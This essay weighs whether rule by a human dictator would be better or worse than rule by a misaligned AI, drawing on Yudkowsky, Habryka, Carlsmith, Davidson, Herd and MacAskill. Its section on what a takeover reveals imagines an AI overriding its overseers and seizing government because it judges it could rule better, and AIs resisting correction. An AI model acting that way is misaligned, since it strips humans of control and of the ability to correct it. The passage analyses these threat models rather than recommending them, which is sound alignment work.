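If a ruler controlled the Milky Way, turned 99% of it into monuments to himself, and left the other 1% to everyone else with no conditions, other people would have a billion stars. If each star supported ten billion good lives, there would be ten billion billion people. A paperclip maximizer would leave none, so nobody who cares about people could be indifferent between the two outcomes.

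Yet if the value of a future grows in proportion to its resources, this one scores 1 out of 100. The ruler has destroyed nearly everything that could have existed, so the strong claim is false. Someone who agrees on all the facts of the story but thinks a billion thriving worlds are already most of what anyone could hope for might score it at 70, which would make the strong claim true.

The same ambiguity affects Soares's bins. A weak utopia can be wonderful and still miss far more than half of the possible value. Soares guessed that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse than it could be with a fully aligned superintelligence.

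### A dictator by name

In the May 2004 paper, Yudkowsky ranks some unwelcome futures above extinction. He doesn't want humanity to hand its destiny to an external god, even a humane one, but "better that than being dead." He also imagines learning that he is one of the 5% of people whose considered wishes are purely libertarian, and that he has thrown away the chance to free humanity. He calls this, too, "better than being dead."

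Those remarks support at most the weak claim, and they are not about a dictator. Neither that paper nor Soares's essay says that bad human rule would keep most of what matters.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and doesn't speak for MIRI, comes much closer to making this argument. He advises readers to "worry much less about" bad people ending up in charge of the future, through no particular fault of anyone's, "than about the future being valueless". He expects Vladimir Putin's considered wishes to lead to a pretty good future, and certainly a better one than those of a random nonhuman mammal or a current language model left to itself.

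Habryka argues that much of what dictators do is meant to keep them in power. They have to buy off cronies and crush rivals whether they enjoy it or not. If an AI protected Putin, he could stop. He also has friends, and people he loves and wishes well. Habryka guesses that Putin is only at about the 90th percentile for evil, because rising to the top of a country selects much more strongly for competence than for cruelty.

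Habryka also doubts that such a ruler would cause suffering on a vast scale by accident. He argues that the ideal cow for producing meat would be something like a factory, not a conscious animal. As for deliberate cruelty, a ruler who hates someone can torture that person, which is horrible, but has no obvious reason to make trillions of copies of them. Habryka is over 90% confident about Putin.

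Habryka's argument is about what Putin would want after careful reflection, and it assumes that Putin has an AI that keeps him from making stupid mistakes. Habryka agrees that things would go much more stupidly in most futures where Putin gets this much power. One commenter doubts that Putin would reflect at all, since people don't like changing their minds. Habryka answers that Putin would have centuries to make himself smarter and would hardly choose to become dumber. But someone can learn a lot of physics without ever asking whether he treats people well. Even if Habryka is right about what Putin would want after reflection, people would have to live under Putin's orders until he reached that point.

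### "Aligned with whom?"

People who worry about those in power often respond to talk of aligned AI by asking whom it will be aligned with. Carlsmith describes the exasperated reply from Yudkowsky's side that everyone is about to die and these people are fighting over a poisoned banana. It doesn't matter who chooses a superintelligence's goal if nobody can make it pursue that goal.

Yudkowsky was already saying this in 2004. He wrote that without a technical solution, the designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome", and he compared arguing about them to planning the victory party before the battle. He found such arguments so distracting that anyone who wanted to speculate on his mailing list about what CEV would decide had to donate to his institute, either $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the Singularity.

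The reply is a good reason to work on alignment first, but a weaker reason to put off the question of who will be in control. Whoever has the AI when somebody solves alignment may be able to settle that question permanently. Yudkowsky evidently saw this, since he spent most of a long paper on what the AI should do.

MIRI doesn't back any government's race to build superintelligence, even though a human ruler might be better than a misaligned AI. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He argued that nobody could truly own superintelligence, and that it would kill Americans and Chinese alike.

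Habryka also uses this ranking to argue against Americans who want to build a superintelligence quickly so that China doesn't get there first. If Xi Jinping's considered wishes would lead to a fairly good future, these Americans have less to fear from losing the race, and a rush that ends in a misaligned AI is a terrible way to avoid losing.

A made-up example shows how much this depends on the strong claim. Suppose a future under your own government scores 100, one under a rival ruler 60, and one under a misaligned AI 0. If you race, you win, but the hurry leaves only a 10% chance that the AI obeys you, so the expected score is 10. If you hold back, the rival can take his time and has a 30% chance of building an AI that obeys him, so the expected score is 18 and holding back is better. But if his rule would score only 2, holding back has an expected score of 0.6, and racing looks better.

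One attraction of the treaty MIRI wants is that it avoids this choice by binding both sides to a halt. Nobody would then have a reason to rush or need to decide beforehand how bad the rival would be.

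## The argument that a human ruler could be as bad or worse

The case for human control depends on a ruler's values being similar to everyone else's. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, having similar values may not help much. A ruler might also want people to suffer, which a paperclip maximizer never would.

### Paperclip maximizers to one another

Carlsmith asks why slightly wrong values should be fatal in an AI but harmless in a person. One of his friends would accept bliss with no contact with reality, as in an imaginary "experience machine". If the friend still wanted this after long reflection and had a superintelligence to carry it out, the universe would fill with blissful people in tanks. From Yudkowsky's point of view, the friend would be a paperclip maximizer.

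People can also agree about nearly everything and still want opposite universes. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, so with unlimited power they would fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering, so they would empty it. Yet Carlsmith remarks that the two groups think alike and belong to the same blogging communities. Even the classical utilitarians might split over which kind of pleasure is best, and each faction would then regard the others' universe as a waste.

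The usual answer is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He also applies Soares's pessimism about AIs to people, whose minds are badly organized too. If inner conflicts make an AI's reflection unpredictable, they should make a president's at least somewhat unpredictable.

Someone who followed this reasoning to its conclusion would trust nobody else with the future, and wouldn't trust himself after reading a book that changed his mind. Carlsmith says neither he nor Yudkowsky holds this view. Carlsmith thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclip-maximizing AI, both because they wouldn't kill everyone and because they would make the future a nicer place to live.

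The best reply to the objection is that people have similar brains and upbringings, so their values probably differ less from each other's than an AI's values would differ from theirs. Carlsmith accepts this but asks how much smaller the difference must be. For the weak claim, it may not have to be much smaller. A universe of people in bliss machines would at least contain people who like being there, and most of us would see some value in that. The strong claim requires much closer agreement, and nobody has shown that reflection would produce it.

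But if the differences between people's values are small enough to survive, as this reply holds, then not every small error is fatal, and an AI that gets human values slightly wrong might be good enough too. To prefer the human, one has to think that errors as large as the differences between people are tolerable and that an AI's errors would be much larger. That position is coherent, but it depends on a prediction about how badly training will go, and the fragility argument doesn't include one.

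Carlsmith suspects that much of the trouble comes from imagining any single mind in complete control. People have never shared one set of values, and they get along partly because courts, elections and the strength of other people mean they don't have to trust their neighbors with absolute power.

### What a takeover reveals

In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson starts by comparing the average person with the average AI, and expects the AI to be nicer. He argues that evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and that ordinary life still does. Developers try to reward only good behavior, and they can watch an AI far more closely than a parent can watch a child.

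But Davidson expects anyone who takes over the world to be unusually self-obsessed, and more likely than most people to have the "dark triad" of personality traits: narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. Some people are also sadistic or vengeful, traits that developers will try not to encourage in an AI. Davidson also thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make enormous blunders, such as mishandling a threat, unless the ruler took an AI's advice.

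An AI takeover also reflects badly on the AI, because it means that some of its training failed. Davidson argues that the training failed mainly at making the AI willing to accept correction. An AI that wants everyone to be healthy and free might push a government aside because it could do the job better. That would be terrible, but the AI might go on to run excellent hospitals. A takeover is therefore strong evidence that an AI won't obey, but only moderate evidence that its other goals are bad.

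Davidson tentatively leans toward thinking that the AI would be less bad than the human ruler, but he gives two considerations on the other side. Like Habryka, he thinks a ruler who already has everything would have less reason to be cruel. Also, future AIs will probably spend much more of their training on tasks that a computer scores automatically, such as writing software, where kindness doesn't raise the score. They might come to care about making progress every minute, or about never doing anything unnecessary, and a universe run by an AI with mostly those goals could be nearly worthless.

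The best reply came from commenters on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay, who said the essay's argument is right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard. If alignment is hard, an AI's good behavior in training reveals little about its goals, so learning that the AI had taken over would hardly lower anyone's opinion of those goals. One commenter pointed out that neural networks often learn something other than what their trainers intended. For instance, a system that researchers trained to identify tumors learned to identify the measuring rulers in the pictures instead.

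The same commenter thought an AI far more likely than a human to cause extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead. They argued that once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. Another commenter was less reassured, because an AI companion could be funnier, better-looking and more loyal than any human subject. This commenter thought a Hitler who no longer needed helpers might have replaced nearly all of humanity with something he liked better.

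According to another comment, which supports Davidson, someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where developers barely succeed with worlds where they barely fail. An AI that was nearly aligned is more likely than the average misaligned AI to have kept some human values, so misaligned AI should look better in this comparison than it would across all possible failures.

Davidson's case therefore depends on his belief that AIs will end up wanting things that humans recognize and mostly like. If MIRI is right that they won't, a callous human ruler is still a better choice than a misaligned AI, unless that human wants a future worse than one with nothing of value in it.

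### Futures worse than nothing

A paperclip maximizer would kill a man for the iron in his blood, but it wouldn't keep him alive to hurt him. A human ruler might, because he cares what other people feel. Someone who cares about loyalty, for example, may want traitors to suffer. A ruler with human concerns could therefore create a much better future than a paperclip maximizer would, or a much worse one.

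Habryka's answer was that a ruler who hates someone has no obvious reason to torture trillions of copies of them. This seems right about a grudge, but a person can also believe that others deserve to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports on a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, 1,084 of whom passed the quality checks and were included in the analysis. One item asked whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted respondents who agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

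These figures are alarming, but people answer strange hypothetical questions unreliably, and an online sample doesn't represent a country. Someone who favors hell in a survey might be horrified if a machine could actually build it. But random clicking is unlikely to explain the figures, since few people would choose all three answers by chance.

Reflection may not help with such people. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* singles out malevolent personalities and fanatical ideologies because both can resist change and can treat harm as good in itself. In an example from the fanaticism essay, the leader of a theocracy gets a superintelligence in 2040 after a career of torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, which he would hate to learn. And if the AI asks what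 he would want if he were more like the person he wishes he were, that person may be more devout.

Not every bad ruler is like this. Some people with cruel urges would get rid of them if they could. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a defender of the essay distinguishes fanatics from "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. Conquerors would in principle be open to changing their minds and making deals.

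Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong and doesn't speak for MIRI, estimated in 2026 that the people most likely to gain control of a superintelligence have a 1% to 10% chance of producing a truly horrible future. He stressed that he was very unsure.

To see what this range implies, let a good outcome under the ruler count as 1, a misaligned takeover as 0, and a horrible outcome as −*k*, so that *k* measures how bad the horrible outcome is relative to how good the good one is. If the horrible outcome has probability *p* and the good one has probability 1 − *p*, human rule has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − *pk*. This is above 0 as long as *k* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*.

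| Chance of a horrible outcome | Human rule loses if the horrible outcome is more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as bad as the good one is good |
| 5% | 19 times |
| 10% | 9 times |

Whether *k* could be that large depends partly on how one weighs suffering against happiness. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively gives bad things such as suffering about four to ten times the weight of good things such as happiness. If the horrible future contained as much suffering as the good one contained happiness, *k* would be between 4 and 10. Human rule would still be the better option at a 1% or 5% risk, but at a 10% risk it would be slightly worse if *k* were 10.

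The good and bad futures may differ in size, though. A sadist wants victims he can see, and one of Davidson's commenters thought that dictators rarely care what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might be fine and only the ruler's neighborhood terrible. Then *k* might be tiny. But a fanatic could care about sinners wherever they live. The good future might also be small, as with a ruler who keeps 99% of the galaxy for monuments. If that ruler's future scores 1 out of 100 and a fanatic's scores −50, *k* is 50, and human rule loses at both 5% and 10%.

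Scoring the misaligned AI at 0 also favors the human. If Davidson is partly right and the AI's future would be worth 0.3, the limit on *k* at a 10% risk falls from 9 to 6.

In *Alignment to Evil*, Tetraspace worries that authoritarians could capture an AI project after a worldwide halt and use it to build a dystopia. That worry could be a reason to exclude dictators from MIRI's treaty. As far as Tetraspace can tell, MIRI thinks a "no authoritarians" condition would shrink the coalition too early, because a halt needs the Chinese government's cooperation and people who are still alive can argue about authoritarians later. Tetraspace considers whether letting the world end would be better than risking such a dystopia, and concludes that it would not.

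### A good future that falls far short

Even if nobody wants a hell, a human-led future may still lose most of its potential value. MacAskill thinks humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, by which he means avoiding both extinction and permanent disempowerment, such as a takeover by misaligned AI. But if humanity does survive, he expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the best it could feasibly be.

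Suppose the figures are exactly 80% and 10%. Removing every risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 out of 100, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 points in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

MacAskill calls a future "mostly-great" if it reaches at least half the value of the best feasible one, which is about the same threshold as in the strong claim. He estimates that human-led futures fall well short of this on average, even without assuming a dictator. A society might have abolished poverty and disease and still be only a small fraction as good as it could be, perhaps because of a moral mistake that nobody has noticed.

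A single ruler could make this worse. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse describe two ways to reach a near-best future. Society as a whole might come to the right moral view, or a minority might hold that view and bargain with everyone else. Under a ruler who shares no power, the minority has nothing to bargain with, so reaching that future depends on whether the ruler happens to be right.

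None of this refutes the weak claim, because a future worth 10 is still better than one worth nothing. MacAskill himself isn't confident that improving the future should take priority over survival, because he doesn't know how feasible improvement is.

His numbers do show that a small drop in the value of surviving futures can cancel a gain in survival. If giving one ruler control removed every risk of extinction and AI takeover, but lowered the average value of a surviving future from 10 to 8, the expected value would stay at 8, because an 80% chance of a future worth 10 also has an expected value of 8.

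### Whether secure power improves a ruler

The future under a ruler might be better than this suggests if power made him kinder. In a 2026 LessWrong debate with a user called cousin_it, Herd argued that it would. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, each strengthening his statement against the other's, and published their statements after about ten rounds, still disagreeing.

Herd thinks the fight for power corrupts, and that people have misread the saying that power itself does. Every ruler so far has had rivals, and many faced torture or death if they lost. They also got terrible information, because their advisers were afraid of them. One of Herd's examples is a Soviet official who promised Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production. He did it by slaughtering so many animals that production collapsed, and later killed himself in disgrace.

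A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could ask for the truth at any time. Herd expects such a ruler to become better over decades or centuries, and he puts the chance of good to very good results at 90–99%. He can imagine everyone having to celebrate a weekly holiday in the ruler's honor for a thousand years. But he thinks most people would rather be a great hero forever than a great villain, if both were equally easy.

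cousin_it replied that the more power rulers have had over people, the worse they have usually treated them. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference. Herd could answer that Leopold wanted rubber and a ruler with robots wouldn't need any. But the early United States didn't need the labor of Native Americans, cousin_it pointed out, and that didn't protect them. Herd's answer is that the settlers wanted their land, whereas a ruler with a galaxy would have plenty.

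One commenter doubted that safety makes people grow at all. People often improve because something goes wrong in their lives, and a ruler with endless entertainment could put off the hard part of growing forever. The commenter imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and matures only if he asks to. Herd may be counting on the ruler to ask for wisdom eventually, but the ruler could easily ask first for something that makes him less likely ever to want it.

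Herd answered that the ruler wouldn't need to grow morally. If he wished people even slightly more good than harm, he could tell the AI to make their lives better, with almost no sacrifice on his part. This is a stronger argument than the one about moral growth because it assumes less about the ruler. It works for a selfish man with a little goodwill, but not for a fanatic, who may already think of himself as the hero.

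History can't settle the matter, because no ruler has ever been at once safe from rivals, well informed and able to do without other people's work. But it can help separate the causes of past suffering. Herd argues that under dictatorships, famines from bad management killed far more people than malice did, and that a competent AI would prevent those famines. The fanaticism essay covers only intentional mass killing, and finds that fanatical ideology was a major cause of eight of the ten worst cases since 1800. Those killings had other causes too, including fear and competition for power, which an AI might remove. But an obedient AI wouldn't remove a ruler's wish to be rid of a hated group, and would make that wish much easier to carry out.

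Both men would rather nobody built an obedient superintelligence. Herd defends a single ruler mainly against giving powerful AI to very many people. He doesn't claim that a dictator would be safe, but he fears that one of those many people would use the AI to build a terrible weapon or a misaligned AI.

Herd's optimism also depends on the ruler wanting an honest adviser. He thinks a ruler would have to ask for flattery openly and would remember having asked. cousin_it expects rulers to ask anyway, as they always have. Tetraspace gives the example of Stalin, who backed Trofim Lysenko, whose theories about crops were wrong, and got rid of the geneticists, but also hired nuclear physicists and got a working bomb. A ruler could likewise insist on the truth about engineering without ever asking for the truth about himself.
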